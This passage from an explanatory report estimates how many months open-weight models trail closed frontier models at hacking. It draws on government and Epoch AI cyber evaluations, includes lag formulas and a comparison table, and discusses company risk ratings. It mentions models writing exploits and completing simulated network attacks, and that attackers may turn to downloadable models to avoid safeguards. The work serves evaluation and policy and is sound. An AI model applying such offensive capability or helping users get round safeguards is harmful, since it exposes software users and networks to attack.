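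Two weeks later the American and British institutes published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never got as far as running its own code, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Those models also completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2.

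However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in a result AISI published in April. This was fast progress for Moonshot, because in November 2025 CAISI had found its earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, particularly at hacking.

These tests also partly support Z.ai's own figures. Z.ai reported ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, and the joint test found 24% and 32%. This doesn't show that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores are right, but its earlier ones weren't inflated.

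On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the newer Moonshot model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. No open-weight model had reached this level before, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The result is surprising because Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's hacking skills. But Moonshot's main concern was writing exploits, and a model can often get through a network using stolen passwords and known weaknesses. The changes may have reduced the model's ability to write exploits without doing much to limit its ability to carry out whole attacks.

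### How to turn a gap in ability into months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, runs open and closed models on the same tasks and looks for a leading closed model that did about as well as the open one. The lag is the time between their release dates:

lag = open model's release date − matching closed model's release date

In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it on 70 short hacking tasks, but on the simulated networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had previously found lags of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

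CAISI combines several benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty on one scale:

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model rated 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). This rating scale lets CAISI compare models that took slightly different sets of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar estimate from October, based on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

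| Tester | Open model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Combined benchmarks | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Index of benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | 4–5 months |

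The CAISI figure and AISI's December figure follow from the release dates of the matching models.

The estimates vary partly because testers measure different things. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than a model seven months older. CAISI put it about eight months behind in overall ability, according to the copy of CAISI's evaluation in nilen (2026), *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*.

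Closed models also improve in jumps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far ahead of the models released in February. An open model that falls just short of those two may be matched with a February model, which adds two months to its lag. This could explain why Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI does for GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking.

The rate of progress matters as well. If testers measure ability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, then:

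lag = doubling time × log₂(best closed horizon / open horizon)

An open model with half the time horizon of the best closed model is 8 months behind if horizons double every 8 months, but only 4.7 months if they double every 4.7 months. A shorter lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean open models have become closer in ability. One study based on time horizons put an older model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind, according to a newsletter summary on 4o4-ai.

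It is unclear whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other skills. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability, less than its figure for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in overall ability, which matched that of a model six months older, than in hacking.

All these estimates may overstate the lag that matters to an attacker. CAISI and AISI compare open models with closed ones whose safeguards are at least partly off, but most attackers face those safeguards. For someone who can't get past them, a downloadable model may already be the best one available. It may also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full run on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

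A model that is months behind the leading ones can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. The flaws were already known, so the result doesn't show that the model could find new ones.

### What the lag means for closed models' ratings

A company can delay the spread of a closed model's abilities by restricting the model, but it can't prevent it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and AISI later found Mythos 5 about equally capable. By November, anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. By that measure, Anthropic's decision delayed the spread by about seven months, and perhaps longer for exploit development.

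*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that progress in open models had already overtaken the debate about restricting closed ones. That was premature, because the best open-weight model at the time was closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview. A seven-month lag is also long enough to be useful to defenders, since Mozilla needed much less time to fix the 271 Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview found.

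OpenAI released Astra in September. If open models remain four to seven months behind, a downloadable model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027. These dates are rough, since AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

The lag affects Amazon's and Reflection's ratings in another way, because both companies compare a new model with what is already public. This comparison makes sense because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally good one. But the standard rises with every release. If each new open-weight model is only slightly better than the last, each can be rated Limited, and the field could reach Astra's level without any single model making a "decisive contribution". Google avoids this problem by comparing its models with a world without generative AI.

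OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't depend on other companies' models, so Astra would keep its rating even if an equally capable model were free to download. But OpenAI could relax Astra's safeguards, because its framework makes some allowance for what competitors have already released.
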